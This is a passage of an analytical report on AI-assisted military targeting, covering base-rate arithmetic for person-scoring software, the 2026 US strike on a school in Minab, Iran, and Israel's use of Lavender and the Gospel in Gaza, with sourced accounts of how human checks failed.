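Counting only the cell also leaves out staff at the at least 21 companies that helped develop the software, as well as the people who label images, maintain the models and collect the intelligence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for a hundredfold reduction in the time needed to target accurately, but Probasco compared numbers of staff.

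Army leaders hope that units using the system will eventually make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. If 20 people split those decisions equally and worked alone, they would have 72 seconds for each one. That might be enough time to reject a tractor as a target, but it would not be enough to establish what is inside a warehouse.

### How software scores people

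From above, a fighter out of uniform looks like anyone else, so software that proposes people as targets relies mainly on records about them. Developers choose features, which are facts the software can compare across people. These might include how often someone phones known fighters, where their phone spends the night, how often they change handsets and which chat groups they have joined. A model learns which combinations are common among people whom analysts have labelled as fighters. It then scores everyone else, and people decide how high a score must be before a name goes on a list.

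The best-known example is Israel's Lavender, whose use in Gaza reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted, according to Kahn and colleagues.

This kind of score measures how closely a person resembles people labelled as fighters. A fighter's brother, a doctor or a local journalist could score highly because they might phone several fighters a week and sleep in the same neighbourhood. The model also reproduces mistakes in the original labels. If analysts had labelled police officers as fighters, the model would become good at finding police officers, and it would appear highly accurate when tested against the same labels.

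Rarity causes a further problem, which is easiest to see with numbers. The ones below are invented and do not describe any real system.

Suppose software scans the records of 1,000,000 people, of whom 20,000 are combatants and 980,000 are not. It flags 90 per cent of the combatants, which is 18,000 people. It also flags 1 per cent of everyone else, which is 9,800 people. The share of flagged people who are combatants is

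18,000 ÷ (18,000 + 9,800) ≈ 0.65

or 65 per cent. More than a third of the people on the list should not be there, even though the software wrongly flags only one non-combatant in a hundred. There are 49 times as many non-combatants as combatants, so a small error rate among them produces a large number of errors.

A spokesperson could describe the same system as almost 99 per cent accurate, because it classifies 988,200 of the million people correctly, mostly by leaving ordinary civilians off the list. Anyone deciding whether to attack a person on the list needs the 65 per cent figure instead.

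If developers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.2 per cent and the software still catches 90 per cent of combatants, it wrongly flags 1,960 people, and the share of flagged people who are combatants rises to 90 per cent. That share falls where combatants are scarcer. With the original error rates and only 2,000 combatants in the million, the software would flag 1,800 combatants and 9,980 other people, so only 15 per cent of those flagged would be combatants. Software tested in a district with many fighters could therefore be right far less often in a district with few, or in the same district after most of the fighters had left.

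### Why the threshold is a decision about killing

Reducing false alarms without missing more combatants takes a better model or better data. With the existing model, a commander can raise or lower the threshold, but this reduces one kind of mistake while increasing the other. The table extends the invented example to three thresholds for the same software.

| Threshold | Combatants flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are combatants |
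|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19,400 (97%) | 49,000 (5%) | 28% |
| Middle | 18,000 (90%) | 9,800 (1%) | 65% |
| High | 12,000 (60%) | 1,960 (0.2%) | 86% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 6,000 combatants and 7,840 other people to the list, or about 1.3 others for each extra combatant. Lowering it again to low adds 1,400 combatants and 39,200 others, or 28 for each extra combatant. If forces attack the people on the list, whoever sets the threshold decides how many people they will wrongly attack to reach one more combatant. The model cannot determine where to set the threshold, because that depends on how bad it is to kill the wrong person and how bad it is to let a combatant go.

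A flag does not have to lead to an attack. If analysts investigate every name properly, a low threshold mostly wastes their time. Checking the 27,800 names on the middle list at 20 minutes each would take about 9,300 hours, or 46 days for 20 people working ten hours a day. Under pressure to move faster, reviewers may spend less time on each name, and the threshold would then have more influence on who is attacked.

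The threshold is also easy to change. A headquarters that has run out of targets can produce thousands more by lowering the threshold, without gathering any new information about anyone. A statement that a human approved each strike is therefore incomplete unless it also covers who set the threshold, what error rate they expected and whether they changed the threshold during the campaign.

### Correct detections and outdated records

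Software can identify an object correctly and still contribute to a mistaken attack. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, reports that during the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike on it. A survivor, Barakat, told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. Whether or not the strike was a mistake, Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but that detection was not evidence of who was inside.

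With buildings, the missing information often comes from a database. Suppose analysts correctly recorded the warehouse as a missile store five years ago. The enemy has since moved the missiles, and a furniture company has rented the building. A new satellite image shows the same roof, so an image model labels it "warehouse" with a score of 0.97. The platform matches the location to the old entry and displays "missile store" beside the new label. The score applies only to "warehouse", but a hurried user could easily apply it to both labels. If other databases have copied the old entry, several sources will appear to confirm it.

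Former military officials and others told Albergotti that the US keeps target lists built up over decades. By their account, much of it from unnamed people, the forces use AI mostly for unknown or moving targets and take fixed sites like the warehouse from these older lists. The date of each record therefore matters a great deal. The school that a US missile hit in Minab, Iran, in 2026 had been inside a military compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

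Records about people go out of date even faster. A phone that belonged to a fighter last year may now belong to a cousin, who is then given the fighter's score.

Image models can help with part of this by comparing old and new photographs and marking changes such as a new wall or gate. According to Albergotti's sources, US reviewers can ask for such a comparison when something about a target looks odd, so the check depends on a person's suspicion. Running it automatically on every listed site would catch more physical changes, but it would miss the furniture company because the building looks the same from above. Finding that out takes a recent source on the ground or someone who looks up the address.

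## Who decided what in the AI-assisted US strikes on Iran?

Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026 alongside Israeli attacks. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites press reports that US forces had never used AI to select targets on this scale. On the first day, a US missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 100 children. By late September the Pentagon had not published its inquiry into the strike, so almost everything known about who decided what comes from unnamed officials.

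### What officials say the software did

The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) gives the most specific account of the software's role, based on interviews with more than a dozen people who spoke anonymously. It reports that Maven suggested targets during the planning, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, and that AI tools assessed the damage after strikes. Two people familiar with the work said that battle planning used to take weeks, and that Maven and Claude together let staff do it during operations. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a similar description from senior US officials, who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them.

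"Identify" could mean that the software found a site nobody had listed, or that it moved an old database entry up the target list. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the US had been preparing targets in Iran for decades. Others said many locations came from Israeli intelligence, and that staff had added hundreds more in the last weeks before the war. Nobody has said publicly how many of the first day's targets came from each source, or how many the software detected by itself.

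Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder, again summarising other reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day from inside Maven. Officials told The New York Times that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to find points of interest for intelligence officers (Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues, *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*). Both accounts could describe the same work. If an officer asks which sites belong to the Revolutionary Guard's navy and a language model returns a list, the entries could be called either suggested targets or points of interest.

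Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." The former senior defence official told the Post that legal advisers review each nomination and that a three-star commander usually approves it, or someone higher if the target is sensitive. That is the normal procedure, but staff may not have followed it in February. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), more than a dozen current and former national security staff said that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. Nobody has publicly identified the person who approved the strike on the school.

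### How much time did each target get?

If US forces dealt with 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, that is one every 86 seconds. Several teams would have worked at once, though. With 20 teams, an assumed number, each team would have handled 50 targets, and the time for each would have been

(20 × 24 × 60) ÷ 1,000 = 28.8 minutes

or about 29 minutes.

Neither figure is the true review time. The 1,000 is a second-hand count of suggestions, not strikes. More importantly, a campaign's opening targets are mostly deliberate ones, and analysts had studied many of these sites years before. The Israeli military has said the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war. Albergotti's sources say reviewers normally review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Over 48 hours, the same 20 teams would have had about 58 minutes for each target.

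An average also reveals little about the time spent on any one target. If the 20 teams had spent 48 minutes on each of 600 targets and no time on the other 400, the average would still have been 28.8 minutes. Three people told CNN that analysts were short of time before the war and first updated information on the targets that seemed most dangerous to US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a Chinese-language report for the news agency Xinhua. According to CNN's sources, the school at Minab was among the targets whose information nobody had updated.

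Preparation explains less about the strikes in the following days. By 11 March the US had hit 5,500 targets, or about 460 a day, and the Pentagon was sending in more analysts to vet targets as conditions changed. Some of those targets would have been new, so analysts would not have had years to study them.

### A naval building becomes a school

The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and satellite images from 2013 show the two still sharing a compound. By 2016 a barrier separated them. According to Barnes and colleagues, satellite images also showed that the watchtowers were gone, the school had three public entrances, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The walls were blue and pink. Images from December 2025 showed what appeared to be people playing in the yard. Reuters (2026) also consulted archived copies of the school's website.

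In 2019 a US analyst noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but recorded this in a digital tool that had no connection to the official targeting database. This detail comes from a June 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which The Decoder summarises from the version in the *Los Angeles Times*. Staff looked at the site several more times in later years without correcting the database entry.

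That database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to the official one. An analyst could record a correct observation in one of them and reasonably assume that the people choosing targets would see it, even though it might not reach them.

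Each entry has a reference number and an agency responsible for updating it. A person familiar with the process told the Post that, for Minab, this was probably either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the military's intelligence service. The DIA had long given Iran's navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea, according to Barnes and colleagues. A minor naval building would have been a low priority.

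The building's label in the entry is still uncertain. One of the Post's sources said US staff had identified it as a factory, and another said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list. Later reports describe the entry as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Any of these labels would have marked the site as military.

### From the entry to the strike

In the last stage before the war, Pentagon leaders pressed officers to supply targets quickly, CNN's sources said. MIDB and MARS displayed warnings that information about Iranian targets needed updating before use. Two sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Officers at Central Command then produced the strike coordinates from the DIA's old data.

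Nobody has publicly described what Maven did with this target. If it worked as the Post's sources describe, it would have displayed the site with coordinates and a priority, and a commander would have approved it as part of a much longer list. This is an inference from how the campaign worked in general. The former senior defence official warned the Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, and thought the site was almost certainly already on an older list.

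The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that normally flies to coordinates chosen before launch, so no pilot was overhead who might have seen the playground. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45 a.m. But Abdollah Karyanipak, a father, told the Post that he got a call asking parents to collect their children, reached the school at about 11:20, and was waiting at the door for his two sons when the missile hit. Both boys died. Airwars (2026) records at least two missiles hitting the school and the pharmacy next to it.

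Collateral damage estimation would probably not have prevented the strike on the school, because the school itself was the supposed military target. An analyst who believed the building belonged to the navy would have had no reason to count children inside it, or to ask whether a night strike would be safer than one on a Saturday morning, when Iranian schools are open.

US forces made a similar mistake in 1999, long before Maven. During the Kosovo war, the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's staff were stretched too thin.

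### How many people died?

Counts of the dead at Minab range from more than 150 to 182. Iranian state media reported the highest count, 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen. Barnes and colleagues cite Iranian officials who reported at least 175. Michigan Public (2026), carrying a report by the broadcaster NPR, gives at least 165, as does Just Security, a US law and policy journal. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180. Senator Tim Kaine wrote of more than 150 in a letter to defence secretary Pete Hegseth (Kaine, 2026).

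Airwars has the best-documented minimum count, with at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded in an assessment last updated in October. Its researchers identified victims by name from dozens of sources and reconstructed family trees to connect siblings and parents. Many of the higher figures date from the first weeks, when people were still identifying bodies.

Estimates of the number of children killed also vary. The U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 13 July, which 25 senators signed, gives about 120. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died. If the senators' overall figures are right, this was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

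### Which human checks existed?

The US procedure gave people several chances to remove the school from the list. The table shows what officials and other sources have said about each chance.

| Check | What reportedly happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the database entry current | An analyst noted the change in a separate tool in 2019, and later reviews left the entry as it was | The Decoder |
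| Comparing old data with recent imagery | Intelligence officers should have done this, and in March investigators did not know why nobody had caught the error | Barnes and colleagues |
| Asking intelligence agencies to vet the target | This step is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it | The Decoder |
| Acting on warnings about old data | Senior commanders bypassed the warnings | Cohen |
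| Looking again 24 to 48 hours before the strike | This is normal practice, but it is unclear whether anyone asked software to compare images of the site | Albergotti |
| Approving the strike | A three-star commander usually does this, but nobody has named the person who did | The Washington Post |

If the sources are right, two of these checks failed, because nobody corrected the entry and commanders did not act on the warnings. The comparison with recent imagery either did not happen or did not reveal the school. The public evidence doesn't show whether people skipped the optional vetting and the final look or carried them out badly. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign.

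There were also fewer independent checks than the table suggests. A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility will consider whether naval facilities are lawful targets, which they are, rather than whether the building is one. Albergotti similarly argues that the final reviewers would have had little reason for doubt unless they compared new images with old ones. A former official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that once a building is in the database, nobody may review it again until someone considers a strike. The main opportunity to catch the mistake was therefore in the last days before the war, when analysts were focused on launchers and aircraft.

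The law requires more than this. Attacking forces must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective (Human Rights Watch, 2026). As the 25 senators emphasised, the US chose when to start the war and had weeks to plan it, so it is harder to argue that searching for the school's website was not feasible.

### Was AI partly to blame?

Officials mostly blamed people at first. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked at whether AI models or other data-processing programs were at fault. The officials suspected human error and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and compile target lists.

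Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts and an internet search would have turned up the school. That may well be true if someone has instructed the system to search the internet for every target, but US reviewers had to ask for even a comparison of satellite images.

Bloomberg's June investigation moved the focus to the databases. It supported the view that people had left an outdated label in place, but also described an analyst who had noticed the change and a computer system that did not pass on the correction. CNN's July report put more of the responsibility on senior commanders. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, one of CNN's sources said US officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened.

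In September, Bloomberg published an account from officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon inquiry, and this one did implicate AI. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the causes the inquiry identified: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) includes staffing cuts among the causes. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline goes too far, because the text lists AI as one of several causes and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything.

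The March and September accounts conflict less than they appear to. No account disputes that the military label was out of date because people did not update the official record when the naval building became a school. Reliance on AI could still help explain why nobody caught the error. An officer who saw the site in Maven with precise coordinates and a priority might have assumed that someone had already checked it. By September, investigators had also interviewed service members involved in the strike, so they may have known things that officials did not know in March.

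But the published summaries do not describe any such officer or specify which task people left to the software. "Heavy reliance" could mean that staff trusted Maven's ranking, that they expected it to warn them about old data, or only that they used it a great deal. Maven's records would help settle this, because they might show who opened the entry for the school and for how long, and whether the warnings in MIDB and MARS were visible to someone working in Maven.

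AI could also have contributed by speeding up target preparation. If software lets a headquarters prepare 1,000 targets for the first day instead of 300, a low-priority naval building may be attacked that day rather than left for a later review. Nobody has published evidence that this happened at Minab. The US could also have attacked a long list of fixed sites without AI, and the Belgrade case shows that an old record alone can cause such an error.

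The evidence is strongest for the outdated entry, which satellite images and many separate reports support. The claim that commanders bypassed warnings rests on a few unnamed sources. The claim about reliance on AI also rests on unnamed officials and is much vaguer.

### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response to make planners look harder for civilians before an attack. It called for measures such as mapping civilians' locations in real time. Allam reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that keeping it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year.

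It is less certain that the programme would have saved the school. Someone mapping civilian life around a naval base would probably look for schools, and this one was easy to find. But the database entry stayed wrong throughout the programme's existence of about three years. The programme might have made a difference only once staff began preparing an actual attack, by which time it no longer existed.

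The shortage of targeting specialists began before these cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said in Bloomberg's June report that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. He saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Having fewer specialists would leave fewer people to update old entries and make it more tempting to let software do their work.

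### The unpublished inquiry

Within two weeks of the strike, a preliminary US assessment found the US at fault, and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. Lawmakers say the general submitted a report in April. In May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end". In July, AP (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings.

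Cohen's sources also said Central Command had not ordered a standard intelligence review of the strike. DIA analysts almost always examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence after a notable strike, but by early July nobody had asked them to. One source said the Pentagon was "in damage control". A US official disputed this, telling CNN that the formal investigation was meant to replace the review and had taken longer because the failures went back years. Sources also complained that Central Command had restricted access to investigators' interview findings, which might have helped officers still planning strikes on Iran avoid another mistake.

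The 25 senators asked for the full report by 20 July. Kaine then asked how analysts can report doubts about a target, and what happens when they do. President Trump, who at first blamed Iran for the strike, told Fox News in July that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". The official US position, as Airwars recorded it in June, was that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

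A UN fact-finding mission published its conclusions in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed war crimes. That is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the finding does not establish whether any software contributed to the error.

### What Central Command changed

Central Command has expanded AI's role in checking targets. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the school strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity and have stricter procedures for updating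 planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

This could help a great deal, because software can check every target when people cannot. Nobody has published an error rate for the new checks, but as an invented example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 planned targets have the wrong label, and the software flags 8 of them along with 99 of the 990 correct ones. Twenty teams spending an hour on each flagged target would finish all 107 in less than six hours, compared with 50 hours for the full 1,000. The software would still miss two mislabelled targets, and reviewers might trust those more because it had not flagged them.

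Minab also shows the limits of warnings. MIDB and MARS already displayed warnings about old data before the war, and commanders reportedly went ahead anyway. Another warning will protect civilians only if someone has to resolve it before the strike can proceed, and it is unclear from the public descriptions of the changes whether this is now required.

Maven still cannot correct the official database, and Pentagon officials say it does not select or remove targets by itself. If it flags a school, a person has to take the school off the target list, and someone has to correct the database entry so that the next planner who opens it doesn't find the same mistake.

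## What did people check in Israel's AI-assisted targeting in Gaza?

Hamas-led militants attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and abducting 240. The Israeli military then bombed Gaza, using software that proposed buildings and people as targets. Several people who worked with this software have described what they checked before an attack, which nobody involved in the Minab strike has done publicly. Nearly all of them spoke anonymously, and the military disputes much of their account.

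### How software and staff produced a target

The Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings, tunnels and other sites as targets. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, describes it as software built on hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media. One algorithm looked for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", a stored list of places and people to attack. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said the software produced 100 new targets a day in Gaza, where analysts used to produce 50 a year. The military has been open about using it. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reports that Israel had struck more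 than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, and that the military said AI was helping to select many of them.

Lavender is an AI system that proposes people as targets. The main source on it is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published that April with the Hebrew site Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They said Lavender compares records on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with those of known militants and gives almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Officers choose the rating at which a person becomes a candidate for attack.

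"Where's Daddy?" is one of several programs that track people on such a list and alert an officer when one of them enters the family home. The officers said the military preferred to bomb suspected militants at home because they were easier to find there.

They said Lavender marked a man, an officer checked the result, and someone then entered the man's name into a tracking program. After the program sent an alert, staff chose a bomb and considered how many civilians it would kill. Fairly junior officers could decide whom to track. One said he had added about 1,200 people "totally of my own accord", because the number of attacks had fallen.

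### 37,000 names and a 10 per cent error rate

Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. That number was a peak, and nobody has published how many of those people the military attacked. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said the total kept changing with the threshold, and that a looser definition of a Hamas operative added police officers and civil defence workers. He said that on days without enough targets, the military attacked at a lower threshold.

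The error rate of about 10 per cent came from a test the military ran about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found that it had correctly linked 90 per cent of them to Hamas. The military then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

A sample of that size is large enough to be informative. If staff checked 300 names, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent level would be

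1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.034

or about 3 percentage points either way. What the staff counted as correct is a bigger problem. They reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's ministries, so a civil servant could count as a success. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its examples of "Hamas operatives" had included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. The share of marked people who were not fighters could therefore have been well above 10 per cent, particularly on days when officers lowered the threshold.

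Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but applying the sample's rate to the whole list is justified only if staff drew the sample at the same threshold as the list.

### The 20-second check

The officers said that for suspected junior militants, the only required check was that the person Lavender had marked was male, because Hamas's military wing has no women. Only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds. He said it did not take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's, that he did dozens of these checks a day, and that he had "zero added value as a human".

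B. also said that permission to bomb still required an examination of the expected harm to civilians. So he spent 20 seconds confirming a target, and the tracking, the choice of bomb and the civilian estimate came afterwards. By the officers' account, nobody checked again during those later steps whether the man was a fighter.

Checking for a male voice would catch few of the likely mistakes. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes involved a militant who had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. If 10 of every 100 people were wrongly marked and two of those 10 were women, the check would remove the two women and leave eight mistakes among 98 people, an error rate of about 8 per cent.

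The officers' accounts do not fully agree. Staff received approval to adopt Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. But another officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. A third source said that tens of thousands of names went into the tracking programs some weeks later, when ground troops had entered Gaza. If E. was right, the military may have bombed relatively few people after a check as minimal as the one B. described, but it could have bombed thousands this way if the third source was right.

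### The military's account

In a statement to The Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition, and commanders to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike.

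The denial that any system makes predictions is hard to believe. In 2023 the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lectured at Tel Aviv University about a system that rated Palestinians by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to footage that +972 Magazine obtained. He did not name Lavender, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. Three people familiar with the military's systems later told The Washington Post that Lavender scores each person on how likely they are to be a militant.

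The rest of the statement is easier to reconcile with the officers' accounts because it mostly describes what the directives require, and an analyst can break a directive or a commander can relax it during a war.

### How long did review take?

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people in 2024 and found much more variation. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the "target factory", where analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender. Two people said the military used to require two pieces of intelligence from human sources or analysts to validate a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war.

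Other people described less checking than that. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which matches B.'s account. This person added, "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work."

Kahn and colleagues argue in a footnote that early reports of strike decisions made within seconds were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. They cite only Dwoskin's investigation, which supports them against the popular version of the claim, in which an officer sees a name and approves a bombing 20 seconds later. But the investigation does not refute B., who described one check among several, and it includes a second source for that check.

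Staff numbers alone don't explain such a short check. If half of the 300 soldiers were on duty at any time and did nothing else, they could have spent three minutes on each of 37,000 names in about 12 hours. Five hours on each would have taken 51 days. The military could not have investigated everyone thoroughly in the first weeks, but it had time to spend more than 20 seconds on each name. One of Abraham's sources defended the practice on other grounds, saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and that in war "you're willing to take the margin of error".

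Other checks also relied on software. Soldiers used facial recognition to compare real-time photographs of people in their homes with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches seemed accurate and would have caught some of the mistakes involving borrowed phones. But the matches could not show whether a man who once belonged to Hamas was still active, which worried some soldiers.

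Senior commanders often lacked the information to question a recommendation. Analysts could click through to the data behind a prediction, but the reports that reached commanders did not show whether information came from an algorithm or a human source. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told The Washington Post. An internal audit had also found that some of the software for processing Arabic misinterpreted important slang. For example, Hamas members used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish the two meanings.

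### Preset limits on civilian deaths

Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the military permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant Lavender marked, and that before the war it had permitted none for low-ranking militants. B. said staff hardly counted civilians in the first week. The limit then fell from 15 to five, which made it hard to attack a man whose whole family was at home, and later rose again. On several occasions, the military reportedly authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians in an attack on a brigade or battalion commander.

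These limits are better supported than the 20-second check. The Washington Post cites a figure of about 15 civilians per low-level member from the Israeli group Breaking the Silence, which collects soldiers' testimony, and a figure of 20 from The New York Times. The witnesses are anonymous, so some may have spoken to more than one organisation. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, said that in 2014 it had accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant.

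US practice against Islamic State was also much stricter. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, said the permitted number of civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

A preset limit can be used to refer riskier strikes to a senior officer, as the old US cut-off was, while commanders still judge the proportionality of strikes below it. Abraham's sources said the military used its limit as general permission for any strike within it. If that is right, a strike expected to kill 12 people went ahead without anyone judging whether killing that particular man justified 12 deaths, even though proportionality requires that judgment. The IDF says it does not make such assessments "categorically".

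The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, published in September 2026, says the military sometimes sets a formula for how many civilian deaths it will accept per Hamas official. The newspaper says the military never intended such a formula to produce automatic approval. It also reports that the air force sometimes diverted missiles already in flight when civilians appeared. If its account is correct, preset figures existed, and the remaining dispute is whether officers still weighed each strike.

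### Counting the people inside

A limit of 15 deaths does not protect anyone if staff don't know how many people are in the building. One soldier told The Washington Post that his unit had to estimate this for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, using the mobile phones connected to a nearby tower:

occupancy = people estimated from phones ÷ people who normally live in the district

The software showed a green light at 25 per cent or less, and a commander could then decide whether to bomb. The soldier was stunned by how crude this was. It missed phones that were off or out of power, and children without phones.

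The estimate could be much too low. Suppose 2,000 people normally live in a district and 1,000 are still there, but 600 of them have no working phone. The software counts 400 phones and reports that 20 per cent of residents remain, which is rated green, when the true figure is 50 per cent. A district average also cannot show that 40 people have moved into one basement.

In June 2025 +972 Magazine reported that the military was still using an algorithm it knew to be inaccurate to declare neighbourhoods empty before airstrikes, and that the strikes had killed hundreds of civilians in the preceding weeks. The program "Where's Daddy?" also provided less certainty than its name suggests. Abraham's sources said that on several occasions the military bombed a house at night when the target was not there, because officers had not checked the alert in real time.

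### New testimony in 2026

The largest disclosure since 2024 is *NAZA*, a documentary directed by Abraham and Rachel Szor that premiered in Venice in September 2026. Its title is the Israeli military's term for collateral damage. Screen Daily reports that 24 Israeli intelligence officers and soldiers appear in it, all as confidential sources. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports that the sources describe mass civilian deaths as a routine part of targeting decisions.

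The film draws on 24 witnesses, compared with six for the Lavender article. If the 24 accounts agree, it is less likely that a few people misunderstood the rules. But the same journalist, Abraham, found and interviewed both groups, so the film does not independently confirm the article. Abraham told GIJN that his sources include people who want to expose what is happening and people who speak openly because they think every action in the war is justified. Admissions from the latter deserve extra weight because they have no wish to discredit the military.

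The military rejected the film's testimonies and complained that the directors had not shown it the film in time to answer specific allegations. It told the Israeli news site ynet that it had never approved strikes expected to kill hundreds of civilians. That contradicts a source in the 2024 article, who said the military had authorised about 300 deaths in an attack on the Hamas commander Ayman Nofal. A paramedic at the scene counted 50 to 70 casualties on the first day. That count can't show whether the source was right, because rescuers were still recovering people four days later and an authorised number is a maximum.

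People who have studied the evidence also disagree about whether Israel's targeting broke the law. GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026) reports that US military officials who analysed the Israeli approach saw no breach of the laws of armed conflict, though they told Katrina Manson that Israel was moving towards more autonomous targeting. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak argue that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. South Africa's genocide case against Israel in The Hague also raises the question of whether software made crucial decisions about bombing.

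### Machine error, thin review or permissive rules?

Lavender could have led to civilian deaths by marking the wrong people, and reviewers could have failed to catch those mistakes. Commanders could also have set rules that allowed strikes to kill a correctly marked man's family along with him. As a simplified example of how much each might matter, suppose the military bombs 100 marked men at home, 10 of them are not fighters, and each bomb also kills five civilians.

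| Change | Strikes | Fighters killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 510 |
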